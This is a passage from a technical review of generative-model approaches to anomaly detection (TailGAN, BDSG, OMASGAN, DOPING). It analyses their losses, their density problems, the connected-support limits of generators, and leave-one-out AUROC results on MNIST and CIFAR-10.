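TailGAN instead takes its density from a GAN, for which it considers two designs. The first is *Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017), which makes the generator invertible and trains it on the usual GAN loss together with the average log-density of the real data. The log-density term is essential for a tail generator, because a GAN trained without it can produce good images while its density is badly wrong. With the GAN loss alone, Flow-GAN gave MNIST test digits an average log-density of 1,604, compared with 3,343 when it was trained on both terms, yet its images scored nearly as well for quality and variety, at 9.24 against 9.37.

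The other design, PresGAN, comes from *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019). It adds Gaussian noise to a generator's output, which gives every point a density, as in MinLGAN. Its loss also counteracts mode collapse by rewarding entropy, the average of −log p over the model's own samples, which is higher when the samples are more spread out. On images made of three random digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations, a standard GAN produced 392 combinations and PresGAN produced 999.6 on average.

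TailGAN derives its density from PresGAN's entropy estimate, which is a weak basis for it. Dieng and colleagues describe the entropy as intractable and estimate only its gradient, which is all that training requires. Even an exact entropy would not give the density at a particular point, because it is a single number for the whole distribution. A standard Gaussian, for example, has an entropy of 1.42, but its density is much higher at 0 than at 4.

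PresGAN's gradient calculation estimates the direction in which log-density rises fastest at a generated sample, and moving the opposite way would lead towards the tail. The calculation starts from the noise vector that produced the sample. PresGAN has no such vector for a sample from B, because a different network generated it.

Dieng and colleagues estimate the density at any point x by finding noise vectors that could plausibly have produced x, drawing more around them and weighting each draw. This is importance sampling, which TailGAN is supposed to make unnecessary. Sampling from a trained B still requires no weights, but computing PresGAN's density at those samples requires them. Flow-GAN would avoid this, but it requires an invertible generator.

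### BDSG in two dimensions

Dionelis and colleagues first tested BDSG on two-dimensional Gaussian data, using the exact density instead of a learned one. They used 1,024 training points, batches of 256 samples, a distance weight of 0.3 and a scattering weight of 0.025. For a single cluster, B was a network with two hidden layers of eight units, and its samples formed a ring around the data.

With these weights, the distance term is much stronger than the density term. For a standard Gaussian cluster, the density at distance r from the centre is $e^{-r^2/2}/2\pi$. Its slope is steepest at r = 1, where it is 0.097, while the distance term has a constant slope of 0.3. Without scattering, each sample would therefore move all the way to a training point, and all 1,024 training points would be local minima of the loss (own calculation).

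The density term only affects which training point gives the lowest loss. This is the point with the lowest density, the outermost one, typically about 3.7 standard deviations from the centre. Scattering prevents all the samples from gathering there. About 64 of the 1,024 points would lie beyond the contour where the density is 0.01, and B can spread its samples over and between points like these.

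The loss contains no threshold ε, so the ring's position depends on the weights and on which outliers the training set includes. With a million training points, the outermost one would be about 5.3 standard deviations from the centre instead of 3.7 (own calculation). A larger training set could therefore move the generated samples outwards even though the underlying distribution is the same.

The scattering term also keeps the ring from becoming infinitely thin. If B mapped two-dimensional noise onto a curve, many pairs of distant noise vectors would land at nearly the same point, and the expected scattering loss would be infinite (own calculation). A band of some width has a finite loss. This problem does not arise when the boundary is a surface of two or more dimensions, as it is for images.

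For data with two clusters, Dionelis and colleagues report an average density of 0.007 at B's samples. The paper doesn't give the clusters' covariance. If they were two equal, well-separated standard Gaussians, the share of data outside a contour of density p would be 4πp, so about 9% of normal points would lie outside the contour at 0.007 (own calculation). That is a fairly broad definition of the tail, since a detector using this contour as its threshold would raise a false alarm for about one normal input in eleven.

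A second experiment used a density learned by the invertible network instead of the exact density. The scattering weight for two clusters was also ten times larger, at 0.25. Boundary precision, the share of B's samples whose true density fell between a lower limit γ and an upper limit ε, was 80% with ε = 0.01. A comparison score based on a grid of points and the invertible network was 68%. The paper doesn't give γ, so the other 20% of B's samples could include samples too far inside the data, samples too far outside, or both.

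Dionelis and colleagues also classified a grid of points as normal or anomalous by thresholding the learned density. Precision, recall, F1 score and accuracy all exceeded 0.99 for thresholds of at least 0.005. This is good evidence for the density model, but the test did not use B.

### TailGAN's entropy term prefers a particular density

PresGAN's entropy reward raises the entropy of PresGAN's own samples. But TailGAN's entropy term does not measure B's entropy, because it evaluates the first model's density at B's samples.

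Combined with the density term, it gives each sample a loss of $w_{pr}\,p + w_e\,p\log p$. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the density with the lowest loss:

$$p^* = \exp\left(-1 - \frac{w_{pr}}{w_e}\right)$$

The preferred density p* is above zero for any positive weights (own calculation). If the two weights are equal, p* is 0.135. The peak density of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is only 0.159, so samples with the preferred density would lie 0.57 standard deviations from the centre, well inside the data. The density weight has to be 3.6 times the entropy weight to lower p* to 0.01.

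The term could therefore be used to choose ε, which BDSG's loss provides no way to do. But its influence would be small. At p* = 0.01, the combined loss is lower than at zero density by only 0.01 times the entropy weight, a difference the distance term could easily outweigh.

### Image densities are too large or too small to store

Both methods use the density in the loss, not its logarithm. This works in two dimensions but not for images. Flow-GAN's average log-density of 3,343 on MNIST corresponds to a density of about $10^{1452}$ when pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1. Double-precision arithmetic can represent numbers only up to about $10^{308}$, so this density would be stored as infinity.

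Changing the units does not help. On the original scale of 256 grey levels, the same model's density is lower by a factor of $256^{784}$. It becomes about $10^{-436}$, which is too small to represent and rounds to zero (own calculation). The density term and its gradient would then be zero for both a typical digit and a meaningless image, so the term could not guide B.

After training on MNIST, BDSG's density term was 0. The term should be near zero if B's samples were at the edge of the data, but it would also round to 0 for samples in the middle. Dionelis and colleagues compute the log-density and then exponentiate it, so they could have avoided this problem by using the log-density directly.

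Their other MNIST figures suggest that B's samples were very close to training images. The average distance from a sample to the nearest training image was 0.8, compared with 66.32 to the nearest image of the digit 0, which they had left out of training. If both are Euclidean distances, as in the loss, the pixel range must be wide enough for two images to be at least 66 apart. A distance of 0.8 then corresponds to a root-mean-square change of at most 1.2% of that range, or about three grey levels out of 256 (own calculation). Most people would see no difference between such a sample and the training image. This is expected without a useful density term, since copying the training data makes the distance term zero.

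### What the dataset comparisons measure

Dionelis and colleagues evaluated both methods partly by comparing loss values for whole datasets. For TailGAN, they trained one model on CIFAR-10 and another on X-ray scans of baggage, where the abnormal scans contained items such as knives and bottles. The other datasets were CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), STL-10 (ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The last column below was calculated for this report as 1% of the distance plus 1% of the scattering.

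| Normal data | Compared with | Distance | Scattering | Reported total | 1% of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 217.72 | 4.60 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 516.49 | 4.60 | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 771.02 | 4.60 | 7.76 | 7.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 569.21 | 4.60 | 5.74 | 5.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 626.26 | 4.60 | 6.31 | 6.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Baggage X-rays | 5161.90 | 4.60 | 51.67 | 51.67 |
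| Normal baggage | Normal baggage | 319.22 | 2.83 | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Normal baggage | Abnormal baggage | 741.39 | 2.83 | 7.45 | 7.44 |
| Normal baggage | CIFAR-10 | 1274.32 | 2.83 | 12.77 | 12.77 |
| Normal baggage | CIFAR-100 | 1309.87 | 2.83 | 13.14 | 13.13 |
| Normal baggage | SVHN | 983.72 | 2.83 | 9.87 | 9.87 |
| Normal baggage | STL-10 | 1706.81 | 2.83 | 17.11 | 17.10 |

Distance and scattering account for every total to within 0.02, so density and entropy contribute almost nothing. Scattering depends only on B and is the same for every comparison. The differences between datasets therefore come almost entirely from the distance term.

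BDSG's results follow the same pattern. Its totals equal 0.3 times the distance plus a constant of about 0.47 (own calculation):

| Normal data | Compared with | Distance | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 1–9 | MNIST digits 1–9 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| MNIST digits 1–9 | MNIST digit 0 | 66.32 | 20.36 |
| MNIST digits 1–9 | Fashion-MNIST | 31.44 | 9.92 |
| MNIST digits 1–9 | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 29.37 | 9.28 |
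| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8.94 | 3.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 23.43 | 7.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 22.36 | 7.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 31.75 | 10.01 |

Each distance is the average distance from B's samples to their nearest images in the comparison dataset. Training B lowers this same quantity for the normal data, so a low value there is expected. A generator that memorised its training images would do even better on this comparison but would produce no tail samples.

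By this measure, the digit 0 is more than twice as far from the other digits as clothes and shoes are. This may be partly because MNIST has about 7,000 zeros while Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 images, and the nearest match in a larger collection tends to be closer. In any case, the measure does not reflect how similar two kinds of image look to a person.

The TailGAN paper reports that the distance to CIFAR-100 was more than twice the distance to CIFAR-10 for TailGAN, but only 1.1 times that distance for Fence GAN and GANomaly. However, the comparison favours TailGAN because the other two models don't train their generators to minimise distance to the nearest training image.

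A detector has to classify one image at a time, and these averages don't show how much the distance varies between images. For BDSG, Dionelis and colleagues propose a distance threshold of 9 on CIFAR-10, where the average for normal data is 8.94. If single images were scored this way and their distances varied around that average, the detector could reject a large share of normal images.

The AUROC plots are better evidence because they measure how well a method separates individual images. In the leave-one-out test on MNIST, BDSG had a higher average AUROC than a variational autoencoder and two earlier GAN-based detectors, AnoGAN and EGBAD. It also beat GANomaly and Fence GAN on the area under the precision-recall curve. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was higher than those of AnoGAN and EGBAD. BDSG could outperform these methods without scoring high, and the results in *OMASGAN* (Dionelis,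 Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021) imply that BDSG and TailGAN each had an average AUROC of at most about 0.61 on MNIST.

### One continuous generator cannot make two separate rings

Dionelis and colleagues designed both methods for data with separate clusters, but a single generator cannot place all its samples on two separate rings. A standard neural network is continuous, so a small change in the noise causes only a small change in the output. Gaussian noise fills its space without gaps, and a continuous function cannot split a connected space into separate pieces. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) use this in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* to show that a GAN's output always has connected support. If B produces samples around two clusters, it must also produce some that connect them.

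The share of samples that land on the bridge depends on how steep the generator is. Suppose B takes one noise value, sends equal shares of its samples to two clusters separated by a gap of 6 units, and has a slope of at most 10. The noise values that map into the gap then form an interval at least 0.6 wide. Because the shares are equal, the interval is centred at zero, where Gaussian noise is most common, and it contains at least 24% of all draws. With a slope of up to 100, the minimum falls to 2.4% (own calculation).

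The general results use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which a straight cut has the smallest boundary of all the ways to divide Gaussian noise into two parts of given probability. Adding noise dimensions therefore does not make it easier for the generator to cross the gaps between clusters. Tanielian and colleagues also proved that with a fixed maximum slope and equally sized regions of noise for each cluster, the share of samples that fall on the data approaches zero as the number of clusters grows. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) describes the noise that maps to the gaps as a "wall" between cells, each of which maps to one cluster.

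Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how steep a generator has to be to reproduce two equally common Gaussian clusters exactly. With standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, the maximum slope must be at least

$$\sigma\,e^{D^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

For σ = 1, this is 90 when the centres are 6 apart and about 268,000 when they are 10 apart. Developers often limit a generator's slope to stabilise training, which makes clean separation harder.

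Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* that the difficulty remains even without a limit on the slope. Any generator that accurately matches well-separated clusters, whatever its architecture, needs large slopes at the noise vectors that lead into the gap. These slopes magnify small errors, including rounding errors in the noise.

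### Are the bridge samples harmful?

In image generation, bridge samples are failures. Tanielian and colleagues ranked a GAN's MNIST images by the steepness of the generator at each one, and the steepest included ambiguous shapes between a 0 and a 6. Discarding the steepest 20% of images raised the share of realistic images from 91.2% to 93.3% but lowered coverage of the real data from 93.7% to 91.8%.

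Some of these discarded images are useful for a tail generator. A shape between a 0 and a 6 lies in a gap between clusters, where normal data is sparse, so it could be a reasonable negative example. The bridge counts against the narrower claim that all of B's samples lie on the boundary, since the middle of a wide gap is far from any data.

BDSG's loss penalises samples in the gap between clusters. A sample halfway across a 6-unit gap is 3 units from the nearest data, so with a distance weight of 0.3, this adds 0.9 to its loss. By comparison, the average density on the two-cluster data was only 0.007. Training therefore favours a steep generator that places few samples in the gap, but it cannot eliminate them.

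For MNIST, Dionelis and colleagues point out that B's samples are on average 0.8 from the nearest training image, well below the smallest distance between digit classes, about 10. This shows that most samples are near some digit. It does not rule out a bridge, because with an average of 0.8, up to 16% of the samples could still lie 5 or more units from the nearest training image (own calculation).

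Connected support is a more serious problem for BDSG's density model, because the density determines the score. Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) proved in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* that an invertible network can approximate data with a different topology from its noise only if the network or its inverse becomes arbitrarily steep. This especially affects residual flows, the type BDSG uses, because their design limits the slope of every layer. In two-dimensional examples, a 10-layer residual flow visibly placed probability outside the data's support. A 100-layer flow did better but required more computation.

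If the first model assigns too much density to a gap between clusters, the detector may accept a foreign input that falls there. B cannot correct this error because it is trained on the same density, and the density term would push its samples away from the gap as if the gap were part of the data. The model can also assign high density to unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to gaps.

Dionelis and colleagues use the scattering term to handle separate clusters. It rewards B for placing samples far apart, so covering two clusters gives a lower loss than collapsing onto one. In their two-cluster experiments, the samples surrounded both clusters. The generator is still continuous, however, so the bridge between them remains, even if it contains too few samples to notice in a plot.

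*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) notes that either disconnecting the noise or making the generator discontinuous would remove the bridge. It uses the second method, with several generators that learn to cover different parts of the data. In the MNIST comparison by Tanielian and colleagues, this raised the share of realistic images from 91.2% to 93.4%, about as much as discarding the steepest fifth of an ordinary GAN's output. A version of B with one generator per cluster could surround each cluster separately, but it would first have to determine the number of clusters.

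## Tail samples used for retraining: OMASGAN

BDSG and TailGAN need a probability density, which is hard to compute for images, and neither trains its detector on the tail samples it generates. OMASGAN (Out-of-Distribution Minimum Anomaly Score GAN; Dionelis et al., 2021) replaces the density with a measure of how much two distributions differ, which a discriminator can estimate from samples alone. It also uses the tail samples as negative examples, first to retrain the data generator and then to train a separate discriminator that detects anomalies.

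### Estimating a divergence from samples

The measure is an f-divergence. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, it is

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \int q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) dx$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so two identical distributions have a divergence of 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with M, the equal mixture of the two:

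$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is the f-divergence with $f(u) = \tfrac12\bigl[u\log u - (u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\bigr]$. An ordinary GAN with an ideal discriminator minimises this divergence, because its objective V then equals 2 JS − log 4.

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed how to train a GAN on any f-divergence without knowing either density. They use a lower bound that holds for any function T:

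$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f^*(T(x))]$$

Here $f^*(t)$ is the largest value of $ut - f(u)$ over all u, which for KL is $e^{t-1}$. If T is 1 everywhere, the KL bound is 0, which is useless. The bound is tight when T(x) is the slope of f at p(x)/q(x), which for KL is 1 + log(p/q). A network trained to raise the right-hand side therefore learns to estimate the divergence using only averages over samples. This network, often called a critic, replaces the discriminator.

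OMASGAN starts by training a generator G on the normal data. Most of its experiments use the KL-Wasserstein GAN, which *Bridging the Gap Between f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs* (Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced. This GAN weights each generated sample by $e^{T}$ divided by the batch average of $e^{T}$, where $T$ is the critic's score for the sample. Three samples with scores of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00 (own calculation). Song and Ermon describe these as importance weights. They make the generator concentrate on samples that already look real, so they do not help it reach the tail. The system uses the weights during training but not when drawing tail samples afterwards.

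### Pushing samples out of the data

The second step trains a boundary generator B to minimise

$$-\,m(B,G) \;+\; \mu\, d(B,G) \;+\; \nu\, s(B,z)$$

The first term, m, is the f-divergence between B's samples and G's. Subtracting it rewards B for differing from the data. The other two are the distance and scattering terms from BDSG, except that distance is now measured to the nearest of 1,024 samples from G instead of the nearest training image. If G doesn't generate some kind of normal image, B can therefore produce images of that kind as "abnormal" samples.

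A one-dimensional example shows how the balance can work (own calculation). Suppose G's samples are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and B's over the same interval shifted right by a. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a · log 2 until the intervals stop overlapping at a = 1, then stays at its maximum of log 2, or 0.693. The average distance from B's samples to the data is a²/2 up to a = 1 and a − 1/2 beyond it. With μ = 0.2, the value for MNIST, and no scattering term, the loss falls until a = 1 and then rises, so B stops just outside the data. Beyond that point, only the distance term keeps the samples near the data.

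The result depends on μ. In an earlier manuscript, Dionelis and colleagues used μ = 8 for two-dimensional data with two clusters. In the example above, that value would stop B at a = 0.087, with 91% of its samples still inside the data. The example counts against their later statement that good settings carry over between datasets, although 8 may have suited the clusters, since the right μ depends on the scale of the data.

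The KL divergence has no such ceiling, as *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) points out. If G's samples follow a standard Gaussian and B's follow the same Gaussian shifted by d, the divergence is d²/2. Moving B from d = 5 to d = 6 raises the divergence by 5.5 and the distance penalty by only about 0.2, so B would keep moving away (own calculation). The KL-Wasserstein GAN may reduce this effect. For a given critic, its objective is never larger than the gap between the critic's average scores on the two sets of samples. If the critic's slope is at most 1, that gap grows by at most 1 for each unit that B moves. But even that growth could outweigh a distance penalty of 0.2 per unit. Something else would then have to stop the samples, such as the limited range of pixel values or the end of training.

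### Images lie on thin surfaces

For images, the Jensen–Shannon version has the opposite problem. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) considers two distributions that each occupy a thin surface in pixel space. Unless the surfaces line up exactly somewhere, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 and the KL divergence is infinite, however close together the surfaces are. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) illustrates this with distributions on two parallel lines, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the lines coincide and log 2 if there is any gap between them.

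An exact Jensen–Shannon term would therefore reach its maximum as soon as B's images differed imperceptibly from G's, and the distance term would keep them that close. A real discriminator needs a larger difference, so in practice B's samples would stop roughly where the discriminator starts to tell them apart, which depends on the network and how long it trains. Arjovsky and Bottou trained new discriminators against fixed image generators, and some reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images were good. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) cautions that GAN training is not the same as gradient descent on a divergence, so results about ideal discriminators aren't enough to predict what happens in a given run.

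It is also unclear how well OMASGAN estimates the divergence in this step. Dionelis and colleagues name B as the trainable network. If the critic is not updated after the first step, its output is still a lower bound on the divergence between B and G, but the bound may be loose because the critic was trained on different samples.

Dionelis and colleagues state that wherever training stops, B's samples lie on the boundary of the data. But they define the boundary as whatever minimises the first two terms of the loss, so the statement is nearly true by definition and isn't connected to low density. They also argue that a minimum must exist because the loss is continuous, but the parallel lines example shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence can jump. In their two-dimensional plots, B's samples surround the data. For images, they show samples from the data generators but do not measure where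 B's samples lie.

### Retraining the generator to avoid the boundary

The third step trains a new data generator, G′, against a new discriminator, C:

$$\min_{G'}\max_C\; \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-C(G'(z)))] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log C(x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-C(B(z)))] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log C(G(z))]$$

C learns to give high scores to real data and to the first generator's samples, and low scores to samples from B and G′. To get high scores, G′ has to produce samples that look like the data and not like B's.

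The loss comes from Rumi-GAN, introduced in *Teaching a GAN What Not to Learn* (Asokan and Seelamantula, 2020). Rumi-GAN is designed to generate a chosen class, using both examples of that class and examples to avoid. In one test, Asokan and Seelamantula trained it with 200 images of one digit as positives and images of the other digits as negatives. Averaged over the digits, a least-squares version had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 118.9 (lower is better), compared with 128.6 for a least-squares GAN trained on the 200 positives alone.

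For the version that OMASGAN uses, Asokan and Seelamantula derived the ideal generator. In OMASGAN's notation, and assuming that the first generator has matched the data, its density is

$$p_{G'}(x) = (1+\beta)\,p_{\text{data}}(x) - \beta\,p_B(x)$$

This adds up to 1, but a density also cannot be negative, so $p_B$ must be at most (1 + β)/β times $p_{\text{data}}$ everywhere, or 2.43 times for β = 0.7, the value used on CIFAR-10 (own calculation). Dionelis and colleagues repeat the conditions from the original proof, which are β ≥ α + γ − 1 and α + γ between 0 and 1. Their settings of β = 0.7 and α + γ = 0.7 meet both conditions, but neither condition limits $p_B$ relative to $p_{\text{data}}$.

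Good boundary samples break the missing condition almost by design, because they are common where data are rare. Take the earlier example of a standard Gaussian with generated samples in the strips from 2.715 to 3.715 on either side of zero. At x = 3, the formula gives 1.7 × 0.0044 − 0.7 × 0.5, or about −0.34. With the non-negativity constraint enforced, the ideal density becomes

$$p_{G'}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; c\,p_{\text{data}}(x) - \beta\,p_B(x)\bigr)$$

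with c chosen so that the total is 1 (own derivation). In the example, G′ produces nothing in the strips and copies the data elsewhere, scaled up by 0.6%. It has therefore learned to leave out rare but genuine data. If B's samples do not overlap the data at all, the ideal G′ is an exact copy of the data, just as in an ordinary GAN, and the negatives change nothing. Retraining can then help only because real networks and real training fall short of the ideal.

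The original formula is always a valid density when the weight on the negatives is between −1 and 0, but then the generator is trained to produce some negatives. Asokan and Seelamantula used −0.2 in one comparison, which makes the ideal mixture 80% positives and 20% negatives, and their generator produced a few unwanted digits. For most experiments they preferred the least-squares version, which can learn the positive class alone. *Controllable Game Level Generation* (2024) later used the original loss with a weight of 0.5 on levels that violate a chosen constraint. A level cannot both satisfy and violate the constraint, so the formula is again negative wherever only negatives occur.

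In 2022, Dionelis and colleagues presented a version of OMASGAN in which the weights on G′ and B add up to 1, as do the weights on the data and G. This changes the constants but still allows a negative density.

### The final discriminator and the anomaly score

The last network, J, learns to score B's samples near 1 and normal samples near 0. Its normal examples are an equal mixture of real data and samples from G′. The anomaly score of a test input x is

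$$\mathrm{AS}(x) = J(x) + \lambda\, D_f(G',\,\delta_x)$$

where $\delta_x$ is a distribution with all its probability at x. The exact value of the second term would be useless for ranking inputs. A generator with a continuous output has zero probability of producing exactly x, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every input (own calculation). With a trained critic, the estimate is the average of T over samples from G′ minus $f^*(T(x))$. Only the second part varies between inputs, so the term amounts to a second discriminator score.

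The earlier manuscript used J alone and reported the same average AUROC as the later paper (0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10), so the added term seems to make little difference to the averages.

### Leave-one-out results and the ablation

On two-dimensional data, training with boundary samples raised AUROC from 0.91 to 0.99. For images, Dionelis and colleagues ran leave-one-out tests and measured AUROC at three stages:

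| Stage | Source of the anomaly score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GAN | divergence from G | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| After retraining | divergence from G′ | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Full system | J and divergence from G′ | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The MNIST average is 0.85 in the main results and 0.84 in this ablation. A second version, built on an ordinary f-GAN, rose from 0.51 to 0.77 on MNIST, so the gain does not depend on one base model. These results are the best evidence among the tail generators that tail samples can help a detector. By comparison, adding MinLGAN's tail term raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only 0.010.

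OMASGAN beat every other method in the MNIST comparison by at least 0.24 on average. This means BDSG and TailGAN scored at most about 0.61, so neither can have done much better than the plain GAN in the table, which scored 0.59. On CIFAR-10, OMASGAN's margin was at least 0.07, so BDSG, Fence GAN and the other methods scored 0.64 or below.

OMASGAN did less well against anomalies from other datasets. With MNIST as normal data, Dionelis and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.71 for Japanese characters and, for fashion pictures, 0.83 in the text but 0.84 in a table. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.76. Hein and colleagues' ordinary classifiers did better on both fashion pictures and SVHN, although they used class labels and OMASGAN does not.

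### Seeds and settings

On CIFAR-10, AUROC differed by 0.05 between random seeds. Dionelis and colleagues say they chose seed 2 because AUROC varied less across classes, with a standard deviation of 0.06 compared with 0.09 for seeds 0 and 1. They could only have known this by testing on anomalies. If seed 2 also had the highest average, another seed could reduce the margin over the best rival from 0.07 to 0.02. Each step of the CIFAR-10 ablation also added 0.07, not much more than the difference between seeds. The gains on MNIST are much larger.

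Dionelis and colleagues chose the other settings by finding the values that gave the lowest loss terms on a validation set of normal images only. This is stricter than the procedure of Lee and colleagues, who tuned their method on examples of the anomalies. But minimizing these terms doesn't fully determine the settings, because the terms trade off against each other. Moving B's samples outwards raises the divergence but also the distance.

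### Boundary samples or any negatives?

The ablation shows that the whole procedure helps, but it doesn't show that the position of the negatives matters, because each stage changes the anomaly score as well as the training. The step from 0.59 to 0.71, for example, replaces the generator and also scores inputs with a new discriminator that has seen B's samples. In the ideal case without overlap, G′ would be no better than G, so the new discriminator may account for much of the gain.

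A direct test would keep the final discriminator and replace B's samples with other negatives, such as noise, blurred images or samples from an ordinary GAN. Dionelis and colleagues did not try this. Lee and colleagues had made a similar comparison for classifiers, and outliers from a GAN trained jointly with the classifier always beat ordinary GAN samples. However, their method also used class labels.

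Old is Gold, a detector from 2020, takes its negatives from an early state of an autoencoder, after a single pass through the training data, when the reconstructions are still blurry. A discriminator then learns to separate good reconstructions from bad ones. Dionelis and colleagues object that blurriness is a narrow definition of an anomaly and that blurry images do not cover the space outside the data. They may be right, but they did not include Old is Gold in their experiments, so it is unknown whether boundary samples work better than blurry ones.

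The OMASGAN paper compares its method with two detectors that generate no tail samples, GEOM and GOAD. GEOM flips, shifts and rotates normal images and trains a classifier to recognise which change it applied. The classifier's outputs are different on unfamiliar images, and GEOM uses this difference to compute the anomaly score. GOAD extends the idea to affine transformations, which multiply the input by a matrix and add a constant. On the one-class CIFAR-10 test, OMASGAN's average AUROC was 0.85, well above the 0.687 of MinLGAN's best ensemble and about the same as GEOM's. GOAD was about 2.3% better than a version of OMASGAN that also trained on flipped and recoloured images.

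Dionelis and colleagues consider it an advantage that OMASGAN needs no hand-picked transformations, such as flipping an image. This could matter for data like network traffic or sensor readings, where flipping has no obvious meaning. However, GOAD's affine transformations work on any list of numbers, and the OMASGAN experiments covered only images and two-dimensional points.

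## When density is the wrong guide: DOPING, and CIFAR-10 models shown house numbers

OMASGAN and the other tail generators treat samples from the edge of the data as abnormal. *DOPING* (Lim, Loo and colleagues, 2018) generates similar samples but adds them to the training set as normal data, because rare normal inputs cause many of a detector's false alarms. Conversely, some unfamiliar inputs have a higher density than the training data, so a generator that searches for low density never produces them.

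### Tail samples labelled as normal

DOPING uses an adversarial autoencoder, which is an autoencoder with a GAN-style discriminator added. The discriminator learns to tell the encoder's outputs from draws from a chosen Gaussian, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. After training, the latent numbers of the whole dataset roughly follow that Gaussian, even if the original data form several clusters. The method then has five steps:

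1. Encode the whole training set.
2. Discard latent vectors whose length is more than three standard deviations above the average length, and keep the longest 10% of the rest.
3. Pick one of these at random and choose a random point between it and its nearest neighbour in the latent space.
4. Repeat this as often as needed, decode the new points and add them to the training set.
5. Train any anomaly detector on the enlarged set.

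Lim and colleagues used a two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 in each direction, so step 2 keeps vectors with lengths between about 21 and 32 (own calculation).

Lim and colleagues tested how far out to sample by decoding points from rings of different radii on three synthetic datasets. Detection improved most at radii of 15 to 20, but at larger radii it was worse than with no added samples. The distant samples resembled anomalies, so adding them as normal data made the detector more likely to accept real anomalies. On MNIST the best radius was 15. About a third of draws from the Gaussian lie beyond that radius (own calculation), so the most useful samples were only moderately rare.

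The MNIST dataset contained 4,750 images of the digit 4 and 250 of other digits, all unlabelled. Adding 500 DOPING samples raised the AUROC of the detector, an isolation forest, from 0.838 to 0.866, or to 0.874 with eight latent dimensions instead of two. Adding the same number of noisy or elastically distorted images raised it only to 0.842 or 0.843. At a threshold that caught 80% of the anomalies, DOPING reduced the false alarm rate from 31% to 26%. This removed about 240 false alarms, but more than 1,200 remained, compared with 200 anomalies caught (own calculation).

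Lim and colleagues also tested four small medical datasets, training only on normal records. DOPING raised the average F1 score from 0.614 to 0.662, compared with 0.626 for a method that interpolates between randomly chosen training points. More than half of DOPING's gain came from the lymphography dataset, which has 148 records and only six anomalies, so the average is a weak basis for comparison.

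### When each label is right

Whether a tail sample should count as normal depends on how often foreign inputs occur there. In the earlier example, normal data come from a standard Gaussian and foreign inputs from a second Gaussian centred at 4. At x = 3, the normal density is 0.0044 and the foreign density is 0.242. If one input in ten is foreign, an input of 3 has an 86% chance of being foreign, so the label "abnormal" is usually right. If one in a thousand is foreign, the chance is 5%, and DOPING's label of "normal" is usually right. If the foreign inputs are centred at 10 instead, almost every input of 3 is normal at either rate (own calculation).

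The relative harm of the two errors also matters. Lim and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a false alarm is preferable to a missed virus. In that case, a developer might reasonably flag inputs that are probably normal.

Both approaches rely on a guess about what the foreign inputs will look like. DOPING has a further risk if the training data already contain anomalies. Some of these may lie at the edge of the latent Gaussian, and DOPING would then generate similar samples and add them as normal data.

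An overall false alarm rate doesn't show how the alarms are distributed. A detector that flags 5% of normal inputs could flag every member of a group that makes up 2% of those inputs. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a milder form of this with a detector trained on fashion pictures. The normal pictures it rated most suspicious had rare designs, such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes.

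### House numbers with higher density than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether density models assign low density to images from outside the training distribution. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

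| Training data | Training images | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

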